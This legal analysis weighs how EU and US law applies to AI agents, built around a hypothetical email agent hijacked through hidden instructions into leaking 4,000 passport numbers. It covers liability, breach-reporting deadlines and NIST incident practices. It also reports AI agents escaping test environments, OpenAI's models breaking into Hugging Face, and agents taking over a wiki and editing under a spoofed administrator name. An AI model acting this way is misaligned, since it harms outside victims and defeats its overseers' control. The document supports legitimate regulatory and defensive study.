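The Cyber Resilience Act has its own programme of 41 standards, none of them specifically for AI agents. Most of the general technical standards are due on October 30, 2027, six weeks before the law applies in full. The working group on browsers left out those with built-in agents because it thought the technology was too new to standardise. The law counts browsers as "important" products, and a maker with no suitable standard to follow must have such a product assessed by an outside body. The group's decision could therefore be expensive for the maker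 of a browser like Perplexity's Comet.

Meeting the Cyber Resilience Act can also satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 for a high-risk agent. Nannini and colleagues describe this as a substitute for complying with Article 15. The substitute is limited because the maker's declaration must show that the product reaches the level of protection Article 15 requires. General standards written for passwords and software updates would hardly be enough to show that an agent resists hidden instructions.

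### Listing what an agent can do

Nannini and colleagues divide agents into nine types by the work they do. Most types use the same basic design, a language model that calls tools, but their makers' legal duties differ widely. The GDPR applies to nearly all nine types because they handle personal data.

| Type of agent | Typical action | Rules it may trigger besides the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Refunds an order | Transparency; high-risk if part of credit or insurance decisions |
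| Recruitment | Ranks applicants | High-risk |
| Coding | Tests and installs software | Cyber Resilience Act |
| Finance | Pays an invoice | High-risk if it judges creditworthiness |
| Sales and marketing | Writes and sends offers | Transparency; rules on electronic communications |
| Research | Searches and summarises | Copyright; Cyber Resilience Act if it works in a browser |
| IT operations | Restarts or repairs systems | NIS2; high-risk in critical infrastructure |
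| Healthcare | Suggests a diagnosis | Medical device law; high-risk |
| Personal assistant | Answers mail and books travel | Transparency; Cyber Resilience Act for some products |

The start-up's agent is partly a personal assistant and partly a customer service agent, and one new task could move it into recruitment. Nannini and colleagues therefore say that the maker should first list the agent's actions. To find out which laws apply, the maker checks whether each tool handles personal data, connects to a smart device, publishes on a platform or operates in a regulated sector.

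An inventory can also improve security. The start-up's list would have shown "read passport numbers", "read email from strangers" and "send data to any web address" together, and somebody might have noticed the combination. But an inventory can't list everything an agent might do. An agent that chooses among ten tools at each of five steps has up to 100,000 possible sequences, too many to examine one by one. The maker can list and restrict the tools, but has to rely on sampling and monitoring to check what the agent does with them.

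### Can an agent that drifts comply?

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements. Drift is a gradual change in an agent's behaviour after its maker has assessed it. For example, a recruitment agent might remember which applicants managers hired and, after a year, favour graduates of two universities. The agent would no longer behave as it did in the assessment, even though nobody had altered the code or the model.

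The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. An agent's choice from a documented list of tools is normally foreseen, but retraining the model on customers' data may not be. Gradual drift is the hardest case because there is no single event to assess. A provider that can't detect drift can't show that oversight, accuracy and security are still adequate. Nannini and colleagues recommend saving regular snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and permissions, comparing its behaviour with the original tests, and reassessing it when the difference exceeds a set limit.

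Their reasoning is sound for an agent that nobody can trace, but it depends largely on that condition. An agent whose maker clears its memory after each task, fixes its list of tools and records its actions might well comply. The Act also exempts changes to a learning system if the provider planned and documented them in the first assessment. A provider could try to define limits within which the agent may adapt, though Nannini and colleagues consider it unsettled whether drift inside such limits counts as foreseen. Elsewhere in the same paper they are less strict, saying that a provider may sell an agent before solving these problems, as long as it has addressed them to the degree the Act requires.

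They were also writing in April 2026, before the Omnibus became law, when they described the bar on such agents as "the current legal position". The high-risk duties now start in December 2027 at the earliest, so the AI Act does not keep a drifting recruitment agent off the market today. The exemption for older systems may even favour drift, because it ends when an agent's design changes significantly, and accumulated memories can change an agent's behaviour without changing its design.

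Official guidance has not settled how a changing system can comply. The European Commission's answer on agents does not discuss drift. The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of technologies that outside assessors use to describe their expertise. The Commission's final guidelines on high-risk classification are due by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), but they concern only which systems are high-risk. Guidance on monitoring systems after sale would be more useful. The Commission's deadline for publishing it is September 2, 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply.

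### Which protections miss the start-up

Article 15 of the AI Act covers only high-risk systems, so the start-up could sell an agent that hands 4,000 passport numbers to a stranger without breaching the article. The Act classifies an agent by its purpose, with little regard for how much it can access. Regulating by purpose spares harmless tools the cost of a full assessment, but much of the danger from agents comes from their access. A booking agent that can read a whole customer database may expose more people than a recruitment agent that sees 50 CVs.

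The Cyber Resilience Act would come closer to the actual problem, but whether it applies may depend on how the start-up delivers the agent. If employees install an app that works with the start-up's servers, the app and those servers must meet the Act's security requirements from December 2027. If employees use the same agent through a website, the start-up may have no duties under the Act. If it also has fewer than 50 staff and modest revenue, it is probably outside NIS2 too. A start-up could leave the Act's scope by withdrawing its app, without making the agent any safer.

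The GDPR's security duty already binds the start-up if it hosts customer data, but nobody checks the agent against that duty before it is sold. Even for the installed version, the Cyber Resilience Act currently requires the start-up only to report certain security problems. The Product Liability Directive separately governs whether the start-up must compensate anyone for a defective agent.

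## Which US rules already cover agents, without a law written for them?

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR. The closest federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, has used it against companies with poor data security since 2005, and Privacy Security Academy's *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (2026) reports more than 90 such cases. The Act applies to foreign companies whose conduct foreseeably injures people in the United States, so the FTC could in principle act against the Dublin travel company or its start-up over the 1,000 customers in California.

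### When poor security is unfair or deceptive

A company deceives people if it makes a claim that would mislead a reasonable customer about something important. Illuminate Education, which stores student records for American schools, claimed to protect those records. A hacker then took data on 10.1 million students, including health information. The hacker used a former employee's credentials and went unnoticed for 13 days, according to Mondaq. The FTC alleged that Illuminate lacked reasonable security and that a supplier had warned it about numerous weaknesses almost two years before the breach. The final order of June 2026 requires Illuminate to run a security programme and delete data it doesn't need.

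A practice can be unfair even if the company made no promise about it. Since 1994, the FTC Act has allowed the agency to call a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

The travel company's customers could not have avoided the leak because they didn't know that an agent was reading the company's mail. Substantial injury would be harder to prove if nobody had yet misused the passport numbers. The start-up would presumably argue that its agent benefits people by saving them time. The FTC could reply that the agent would have saved nearly as much time with a list of approved destinations, so leaving the list out brought little benefit.

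### The limits set by Wyndham and LabMD

Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and took card details from more than 619,000 customers. The FTC put the resulting fraud at $10.6 million or more. Wyndham challenged the FTC's power to treat poor cybersecurity as unfair, but the Third Circuit confirmed that power in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015). The appeal came before any trial, so the judges assumed that the FTC's allegations were true.

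Some of those allegations would apply to an agent with little change. The FTC alleged that Wyndham failed to restrict outside vendors' connections to specified internet addresses or to give vendors only temporary, limited access. Security agencies now recommend the same controls for agents, in the form of approved destinations and short-lived credentials.

Wyndham objected that it hadn't been told which security measures the law required. The judges replied that a company had enough warning if it could reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct unfair. According to JD Supra, they thought Wyndham certainly had that warning after the second attack. A start-up selling an email agent in 2026 has also had plenty of warning about hidden instructions, although no court has decided which defences against them are reasonable.

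LabMD, a medical testing laboratory, had more success challenging the FTC. An employee had installed a file-sharing program that exposed details of about 9,300 patients, and the FTC ordered the company to set up a reasonable security programme. A federal appeals court cancelled the order in 2018. According to Justia's summary, *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the order prohibited nothing specific and required LabMD to meet "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness". Dechert points out that the judges assumed LabMD's security had been unfair without reviewing that finding.

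LabMD therefore limits what the FTC can order more than what it can investigate. An order to "make the agent reasonably secure" might fail for the same reason. An order forbidding the start-up to connect passport numbers to an agent that reads email from outsiders would be much easier to enforce.

### What an agent provider would have to do wrong

A leak alone would not put the start-up in breach. The clearest violation would be a false claim, such as advertising that the agent ignores hidden instructions when the start-up had never tested whether it does, or that a person approves every transfer of customer data when the default settings require no approval.

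It would not matter that the start-up made these claims to a business. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 for falsely claiming to sell an AI marketing service that listened to people's conversations. Their customers were other businesses, and DLA Piper (2026) cites the case as evidence that the FTC will act for businesses as well as individuals.

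If the start-up had made no false claim, the FTC would need facts closer to Wyndham's. Suppose a customer had told the start-up in spring that an email had hijacked its agent, and the start-up kept selling the agent with unrestricted access to the web. The start-up would have known of a serious danger and ignored an inexpensive fix. Moltbook's unprotected database would be an easier case than either, because access rules for databases are long established.

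The start-up might rely on the FTC's reversal over Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The FTC obtained an order against Rytr in 2024 and withdrew it in December 2025. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, had objected from the start to punishing a developer because others might misuse a general-purpose tool. According to Mondaq, the FTC is now doing less about what AI products can do and still acts on false claims about them. But Rytr's customers would have had to choose to deceive people. The travel company used its agent as intended, so an insecure agent looks more like Illuminate's databases than Rytr's writing tool.

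The FTC has broad authority but limited power to obtain money from violators. Since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, it usually has to win an administrative order and then sue in federal court to recover money for consumers. It can seek civil penalties, currently [$53,088 per violation](), mainly under particular statutes.

AGG's *FTC Enforcement Priorities* says the FTC appears to be favouring those statutes. A company that breaks an FTC order also risks penalties. Illuminate's order lasts ten years instead of the usual twenty, according to Inside Privacy. It imposed no fine, but Mondaq reports that California, Connecticut and New York obtained $5.1 million over the same breach.

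### What the FTC has said and done about agents

In April 2026, FTC Chair Ferguson told Congress that the agency should not become an all-purpose AI regulator (Koenig 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). His tone towards developers hardened after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. At a Reuters event on September 25, he argued that companies describe agents as if they were people to avoid responsibility for what their tools do. Zweifel-Keegan calls this the administration's clearest message so far on liability for agents in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*.

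Ferguson argued that nobody would blame a tool for doing what someone told it to do. His argument works well for the security tests, in which a developer had told its models to hack something, but less well for the travel company, whose agent followed a stranger's instructions. The FTC would have to show that the start-up or the travel company had made the hijacking too easy.

Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies will in effect need unalterable logs of who authorised each task and what limits applied. Such logs would help a company defend itself, but Ferguson's conference remark does not create a legal duty to keep them.

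On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests for evidence. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The agency also planned to compel senior executives to answer questions. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands to CBS News, which reported that the investigation began in the summer (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The demands are not accusations, but the request for marketing material suggests that the FTC is comparing the companies' promises with their conduct.

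Voluntary promises could matter for the same reason. Leading developers signed safety commitments at the White House in late September, and Zweifel-Keegan expects the FTC to act if the developers break them. According to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, dismissed the commitments, called self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure", and asked Congress to help regulate AI.

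### Health and financial data

HIPAA, the main federal law on medical privacy, applies to health insurers, most healthcare providers, and the companies that handle patient data for them. If a hospital used the start-up's agent to answer patients' emails, the start-up would normally be a "business associate". It would need a contract with the hospital and would have to assess risks, control access and record activity in systems holding electronic patient data. For many purposes, HIPAA also limits the use of patient data to the minimum necessary, a rule similar to least privilege.

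HIPAA protects data according to who holds it. If a patient downloads her records and gives them to a personal agent, the company behind that agent is usually outside HIPAA, even though the records are the same. The FTC has also withdrawn a policy that required health apps to warn users about breaches, according to Law360's *FTC Chucks Biden-Era Health App Breach Notification Rule*.

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act covers financial data. The FTC enforces the Act's Safeguards Rule against lenders, tax preparers and other financial businesses that are not banks, while banks answer to their own regulators. The rule is much more specific than Section 5. It requires a named person in charge of security, access limited to the customer information each user needs, encryption, logs of users' activity, and oversight of suppliers. Larger firms must also test their security regularly. A mortgage broker using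 the start-up's agent would have to apply these requirements to the agent. The rule also covers travel agencies that operate in connection with financial services, but the Dublin company only sells trips, so it is probably exempt.

In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA, the body that oversees American stockbrokers, warned that agents may act without human approval, exceed what the user intended, mishandle sensitive data, or take so many steps that nobody can reconstruct their decisions. It suggested monitoring agents' access, recording their actions and deciding where a person must step in. The report creates no new duties, because FINRA holds that its existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses.

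### State law

Many states require businesses to protect residents' personal data with reasonable security. California's law covers a name combined with an unencrypted passport number, so it would apply to the records that the travel company's agent leaked. Like Section 5, the law does not mention agents and leaves a regulator or court to decide what was reasonable. California's separate rules on who may sue and for how much apply only when somebody claims compensation.

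The California Consumer Privacy Act applies to, among others, companies that do business in the state and have yearly revenue above about $26.6 million. The travel company's revenue is well over that amount and it sells to 1,000 Californians, so it is probably covered. Regulations in force since January 2026 add three sets of duties.

| Duty | When it applies | Dates | Travel company |
|---|---|---|---|
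| Risk assessment | Activities with significant privacy risk, including most uses of sensitive data | Before new activities begin; by December 31, 2027 for those already under way in 2025 | Probably yes, because passport numbers are sensitive data |
| Notices and rights on automated decisions | Software replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgment on jobs, loans, housing, education or healthcare | January 1, 2027 | Not for bookings; possibly for ranking job applicants |
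| Cybersecurity audit | Large-scale use of data, such as sensitive data on 50,000 Californians, or most revenue from selling or sharing data | First reports due from April 2028 to April 2030, largest companies first | No, because it has too few Californian customers |

The risk assessment is the most useful of these for the travel company, which would have to weigh the benefits of giving an agent access to passport numbers against the danger to customers. The audit would examine security controls more closely, but the company's California business is too small for it to be required, however much access the agent has.

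Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 and replaced it in 2026, before the original took effect. The original would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. The replacement, which starts on January 1, 2027, drops that general duty. It mainly requires companies to tell people when software materially influences such a decision, explain unfavourable results, and let people correct their data and ask for human review. The new law could apply to an agent that rejects job applicants. It would not apply to an agent that leaks a customer database, but Colorado's separate requirement of reasonable security still would if the database held residents' data.

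The FTC may challenge some state AI laws. Its proposed 2026 policy statement names Colorado's AI Act as an example of a state law that federal law may override, because the act appears to make companies alter what their models produce. TechFreedom's *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026), from a Washington think tank, had argued in March that the text of Section 5 "preempts no state law" and that such statements cannot bind the states. Ordinary security laws are unlikely to be affected either way, since they do not regulate what a model produces.

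### Data and people that these rules miss

The same agent can fall under strict, loose or hardly any security rules depending on who uses it. The Safeguards Rule requires a mortgage broker to limit the agent's access and log its activity, while a travel company must decide for itself what "reasonable" security means. Neither the FTC Act nor California's privacy law bases its duties on how dangerous a tool's access is.

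Personal agents are the largest gap. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home is not a hospital, a lender or a business under California's privacy law, so these rules will rarely apply if the agent leaks a friend's data. The FTC also has limited authority over non-profits, so it might be unable to act against the foundation that looks after OpenClaw. The FTC could still act against a company that sold an insecure product built on the same code.

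### Whether broad, old rules adapt better

Supporters of relying on existing law can point out that Section 5 came to cover hacking without an amendment. Congress deliberately left a list of unfair practices out of the original 1914 law because businesses could always invent more. The FTC can therefore apply the same wording to a stolen password, an open database or a hijacked agent. Detailed AI laws have fared worse so far. Colorado replaced its law before using it, and the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI by more than a year. Ferguson opposes new laws for now and would consider them only if consumer protection and product liability law proved insufficient.

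But regulators usually enforce a broad rule after the harm has happened, and companies can't be sure beforehand what it requires. Most FTC security cases end in settlements, so courts have explained little about what counts as reasonable security. The FTC's view can also change with its leadership, as it did in the Rytr case, and Privacy Security Academy reports that the agency has withdrawn much of the business guidance it published under Khan.

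Companies themselves might benefit from more detailed rules. Hengesbaugh, in *AI agents raise new cybersecurity and liability questions*, argues that a firm that had met a standard of care set out in AI legislation could use this in its defence if something still went wrong. The start-up has no such standard today. A detailed statute could quickly go out of date, though, so it may be better to keep the broad duty and let regulators refer to technical standards that experts can revise as attacks change. The Safeguards Rule already works partly this way. It sets a few basic controls and requires firms to adjust the rest to their own risk assessments and test results.

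## Who must be told when an agent exposes data, and how fast?

The rules on reporting a leak set deadlines as short as 24 hours. They are more exact than the rules on security, where most of the laws that cover agents leave companies to work out what "appropriate" or "reasonable" means. One leak can start several deadlines for different companies, and each report may go to a different recipient.

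### The first weeks after the leak

Suppose the start-up hosts the travel company's agent and keeps its logs. At 09:00 on a Monday, an engineer at the start-up notices that the agent has sent a large file to an unknown server. By 11:00 she has confirmed that the file contained customer records.

Article 33 of the GDPR requires the start-up, as a processor, to tell the travel company "without undue delay". It phones at 15:00, and the travel company, as the controller, then has 72 hours, until 15:00 on Thursday, to notify Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). The travel company must describe the leak, the likely consequences, its response and roughly how many people are affected, but it can send missing details later. A company need not report a leak that is unlikely to put anyone at risk, but that exception hardly applies here, because a thief has 4,000 passport numbers.

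Article 34 also requires the company to tell its customers without undue delay if the leak is likely to put them at high risk. Names and passport numbers are useful for identity fraud, so the company should expect to write to all 4,000 customers. It would not have to notify them if encryption had made the data unreadable to the thief. Encrypting the database would not have done this, because the database decrypts records for any program with valid credentials, and the agent sent them out in readable form.

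California's breach law gives the company 30 calendar days from discovering the leak to notify the 1,000 Californians. The company may take longer if the police ask it to wait, or if it needs time to find out how far the leak went and secure its systems. Because it is notifying more than 500 residents, it must also send a sample of the notice to the state's attorney general within 15 days of notifying them.

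The start-up may have a tighter deadline of its own. If its agent is a product under the Cyber Resilience Act, it must send an early warning within 24 hours, by 11:00 on Tuesday, and a fuller notification by 11:00 on Thursday. Both go through a single online platform to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. This duty has applied since September 2026, including to products already on sale. Small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they must still send the warning.

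| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Travel company's leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Processor | Any personal data breach | Without undue delay | Controller | **Applies** to the start-up if it hosts the agent |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Controller | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after becoming aware | Data protection authority | **Applies** to the travel company |
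| GDPR, Article 34 | Controller | Breach likely to put people at high risk | Without undue delay | Affected people | **Applies** to the travel company, for all 4,000 customers |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturer | Vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or severe incident affecting the product's security | 24 hours, then 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix is available, or for an incident one month after the 72-hour notification | CSIRT and ENISA; affected users must also be told | **Applies** to the start-up if it sells an app; **probably not** if customers only use a website |
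| NIS2, Article 23 | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors | Significant incident | 24 hours, then 72 hours; final report one month after that | CSIRT or national authority | **Does not apply** to the travel company, because travel agencies are not a listed sector; the start-up is probably too small |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incident, such as a death or a violation of fundamental rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority | **Does not apply**, because a booking agent is not high-risk and the high-risk rules start in December 2027 at the earliest |
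| California Civil Code, section 1798.82 | Business that owns the data | An unauthorised person has acquired unencrypted personal information, or probably has | 30 calendar days after discovery | Affected Californians | **Probably applies** to the travel company, for 1,000 customers |
| California Civil Code, section 1798.82 | The same business | Notice to more than 500 Californians | 15 calendar days after that notice | Attorney general | **Probably applies** to the travel company |

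If the travel company markets trips to people in Britain, it must also notify the ICO within 72 hours under the UK GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the EU deadline to 96 hours and requiring a report to the authority only when a leak is likely to put people at high risk. The travel company would have had to report under that test too.

The AI Act separately requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The voluntary code of practice for these developers gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The duty to report under the Act is more relevant to an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face than to a leak from one customer's mailbox agent.

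### Whether a leak by the company's own agent is a breach

The travel company might argue that there was no breach to report. It had authorised the agent to read the database and use the web, and nobody broke through a security barrier.

The travel company's argument would almost certainly fail. The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to, among other things, "unauthorised disclosure of, or access to, personal data", and the definition also covers accidents. The company had authorised the agent's access, but it had not authorised anyone to give the records to an attacker. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines on breach notification include similar cases. In one, an employee who is about to leave copies customer data that he may use only for his job. His credentials are valid, but the Board still treats the copying as a breach that his employer must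 report. It also treats emailing personal data to the wrong person as a breach.

The same reasoning applies to a leak without an attacker. If the agent had misread a request and sent the customer list to the wrong hotel, that would be an accidental disclosure. A harder case is an agent that reads all 4,000 records to answer one email but sends none of them out. The company has probably used more data than it needed, which violates the GDPR's rule on minimisation. Whether this alone is a breach of security is doubtful, because no outsider has seen the data and the company had given the agent access to it.

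Under California's law, the duty to notify depends on whether an unauthorised person acquired the data. The law exempts good-faith acquisition by "an employee or agent" of the business for the business's purposes. Legislators wrote this with human agents in mind, but a company could argue that the exception covers software. Even if a court agreed, the exception would not help the travel company, because it does not apply if the data is disclosed further without authorisation. The acquisition test matters more when an agent posts records on a public web page and nobody knows whether anyone copied them. The posting is already a disclosure under the GDPR, but in California the company would have to judge whether it was reasonable to believe that an unauthorised person had acquired the records.

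Whether the start-up must report an exposure depends partly on whether an attacker was involved. The Cyber Resilience Act calls a vulnerability "actively exploited" only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it. A vulnerability that let hidden instructions extract 4,000 records from a customer's database would probably qualify. An agent taking an airline password from an old email would not, because no attacker was involved, and the start-up would have to report it only if it was a severe incident affecting the product's security. A researcher who hijacks the agent in a good-faith test does not trigger the reporting duty either.

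### When only the agent provider can see the leak

The GDPR's 72 hours start when the controller becomes "aware" of the breach. According to the Board's guidelines, that means being reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. Under the guidelines, a company that hears of a possible breach may first investigate briefly, and it does not count as aware during that time. If a processor discovers the breach, the controller becomes aware when the processor informs it.

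Under that rule, the travel company's deadline starts at 15:00 on Monday, when the start-up phones. If the start-up had waited three weeks to call, the travel company might still have had its full 72 hours, but its customers would have gone three weeks without knowing that a thief had their passport numbers. The start-up would have broken its own duty to report without undue delay, but a start-up worried about losing a customer has a reason to keep investigating before reporting.

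The DPC closed part of this gap when it fined Twitter's Irish company 450,000 euros in 2020. A bug had made some users' private tweets public. Twitter's American company, the processor, had identified the bug as a possible breach by January 3, 2019, but its staff failed to follow the procedure for telling the Irish company, the controller. The Irish company found out on January 7 and notified the DPC the next day. The DPC decided the Irish company should have known by January 3, because a controller cannot excuse a late report by blaming its processor for failing to follow the agreed procedure.

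The travel company has far less influence over an unrelated start-up than one Twitter company had over another, so the DPC might be more lenient. But its reasoning does not depend on common ownership. The GDPR requires a controller to choose a reliable processor and sign a contract that obliges it to help with breach reports. The travel company would be in a much stronger position if that contract gave the start-up 24 hours to report a suspected leak and gave the travel company direct access to the agent's logs. The start-up would need a similar promise from the model developer if the developer's servers also handle the data.

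The company may also hear about the leak from somebody else. Suppose a customer writes that her passport number is for sale online, and the start-up says it needs three weeks to check its logs. The complaint alone may not make the company reasonably certain, since the number could have leaked from an airline, but a regulator would probably not accept three weeks as a brief investigation. The safer course is to send the DPC a preliminary report and correct it later. The Board's guidelines say that a company faces no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach.

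If the agent runs on the travel company's own computers, the travel company holds the logs instead, and the start-up learns of the attack only if its customer tells it. Once aware, the start-up may have to warn the authorities within 24 hours.

Hengesbaugh (2026) writes in *Thought for the week* that many companies have tested their response plans against ransomware and stolen credentials, but not many have updated those plans for AI incidents.

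### The American practices for incidents in training and testing

The ten voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 follow the course of an incident.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and securing the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, retaining and analysing evidence; 6. Limiting the activity and shutting it down |
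| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before the agent resumes |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying the government; 10. Sharing information publicly |

The agencies use the term "control incident" for significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These policies, controls or measures may be "explicit or implicit", so an action can count even if the operator never thought to forbid it. The action does not have to involve hacking or affect anyone outside the organisation. An unauthorised payment by an agent can also count.

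A "near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. In Anthropic's tests, a configuration mistake left an internet connection open. If the models had never used it, the mistake could have counted as a near-miss. Recording such events lets a developer fix a weakness before it harms another company. The agencies advise organisations to agree in advance on the signs of both kinds of event and on how to score their severity, though the agencies' own work on a common severity scale is still planned.

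Under a footnote, an action caused by a malicious prompt injection counts as instructed and so is not the primary cause of a control incident. This excludes the travel company's leak. When the NSA (2026) announced the practices, it defined control incidents more loosely, as significant actions "outside of the user's intent", and gave the movement of sensitive data to unauthorised systems as an example. The leak fits that description, but the document is a better guide than the announcement to what the agencies meant.

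The exclusion is a reasonable way to divide the work, because an outsider who steals records through an agent causes an ordinary cybersecurity incident, and NIST already has guidelines for those. But the two kinds of incident can look identical at first. On Monday morning, the start-up's engineer can't tell which kind it is until she finds the supplier's email, so the practice on evidence matters even for deciding whether the rest of the document applies.

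No one can warn the victim of an intrusion until someone notices it. Johnson reports that many of the developers' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes from test environments may have happened over the summer of 2026. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress that developers now rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models, because there is too much data for people to read. The agencies caution against relying on AI monitors alone.

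Unlike the European deadlines, the practice of notifying the government creates no legal duty. NIST's slides from a May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish a formal report to a designated public body from the continuous exchange of safety information among developers, researchers and governments. This exchange helps others learn from an incident, but it does not ensure that any particular authority hears about it.

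When disclosure is left to the developer, an incident can stay out of public view for months, as one at OpenAI did. OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving their tasks. From May 26 they made some edits under an administrator's name with one letter swapped for a nearly identical Cyrillic one. The story became public only in early September. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, writes that OpenAI seems to have known about it for months. A developer that followed practices 8 and 10 would have contacted the wiki's operator and told the public, but following them is voluntary.

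### Whether the practices neglect victims

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the document leaves victims "dangerously exposed". This is largely fair as a description of who the document is for. A company like Hugging Face, which has to recognise an intruding agent and shut it out, is not among its main readers and gains no right to be told anything.

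One of the text's ten practices is coordinating with affected parties. The agencies also want developers to set up a channel for outsiders to report an incident and send information about it. Such a channel would have been useful in July, when Hugging Face announced the intrusion four days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own models. Several of the preventive practices also protect potential victims, such as restricting an agent's network access to a list of approved destinations and building a way to stop the agent quickly.

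All of this depends on the developer whose agent caused the harm, and that developer may prefer to stay quiet. The travel company's customers are better protected in this respect, because the GDPR requires the company to tell them. If an agent under test broke into a system and took personal data, the victim company could itself have to notify its customers under the GDPR or California's law, and it would need the developer's evidence to write the notice.

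More guidance is likely. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a meeting of more than 400 participants, treats incidents more broadly, including both attacks on AI systems and the systems' unintended actions. It lists future work that includes updating NIST's general guidelines on incident response and clarifying how model developers, deployers and users should share responsibility.

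## Who is liable today when an insecure agent exposes data?

Suppose a letter from the travel company tells a customer in San Diego that a stranger has her name and passport number. The attacker owes her compensation, but nobody knows who the attacker is, so she turns to the companies behind the agent. Her strongest claims are against the travel company, under the GDPR in Ireland and under a Californian statute that sets an amount of damages per person. The start-up is harder to sue, and the model developer is harder still. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) also finds that gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers.

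### Negligence

Some American courts accept that a company holding personal data owes a duty of care to the people the data is about. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), thieves stole data on about 62,000 employees of a hospital group and used some of it to file false tax returns. Pennsylvania's highest court held that the employer had to take reasonable care in storing the data, and that the thieves' crime did not remove this duty. The ruling does not bind California courts, but the travel company, like the hospital group, collected sensitive data and kept it on a system that outsiders could reach.

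The start-up has never dealt with the customer. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, expects defendants in AI cases to stress that they lacked a direct relationship and control. These arguments should help the model developer more than a company that sells an email agent. The developer supplied a general-purpose model and didn't choose which databases to connect to it, while the company knows that mailboxes are full of other people's data.

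The customer must then show that the company was careless. American judges sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose a list of approved destinations would cost the travel company 5,000 euros a year to maintain and would remove a 2% yearly chance of a leak that costs its customers 400,000 euros. P × L is then 8,000 euros, so the company should have kept the list. Courts rarely have such precise figures. P is especially uncertain for agents because published tests reveal little about how often criminals try to hijack them.

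Security standards help a court decide what care was reasonable. The customer could point out that cybersecurity agencies in five countries had advised against giving agents broad access to sensitive data. The travel company could reply that most of its competitors connect their agents in the same way, but common practice is only evidence of reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand found tugboats unfit for sea because they lacked radios that would have warned of a storm, although few tug owners had installed them. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects the standard of care for agents to rise quickly, so an arrangement that looks reasonable today may look negligent once better practices are common.

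A company's own documents can help either side. Hogan Lovells note that risk assessments and testing records may be critical in deciding what a company could foresee. If the start-up's testers hijacked the agent in spring and the start-up changed nothing, their report would be the customer's best evidence. Skipping the tests would hardly make the start-up safer, because selling an untested email agent is also hard to defend.

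The attacker's crime probably does not break the chain of causation. American courts generally hold a defendant responsible for a third party's crime if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A hotel that leaves its room keys on an open counter can't avoid liability by pointing to the burglar who used one. Similarly, the risk of hidden instructions is the main reason not to let an agent read strangers' email while it has access to passport numbers and the web. The travel company needed to foresee only this kind of attack, not the particular email. A few years ago, it might have persuaded a judge that nobody in its position would have foreseen such an attack, but by 2026 a US government test, OWASP's list and the allied agencies' guidance had all described the danger.

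The customer must also prove that the carelessness caused her injury. If someone opens a bank account in her name, the passport number they used might have come from another source, such as an airline. She would also have to show that a reasonable precaution, such as a list of approved web addresses, would have stopped the leak. The company would argue that a hijacked agent could have got around the list by emailing the records. Hogan Lovells considers causation perhaps the hardest element to prove in AI cases, because models are opaque and developers keep changing them.

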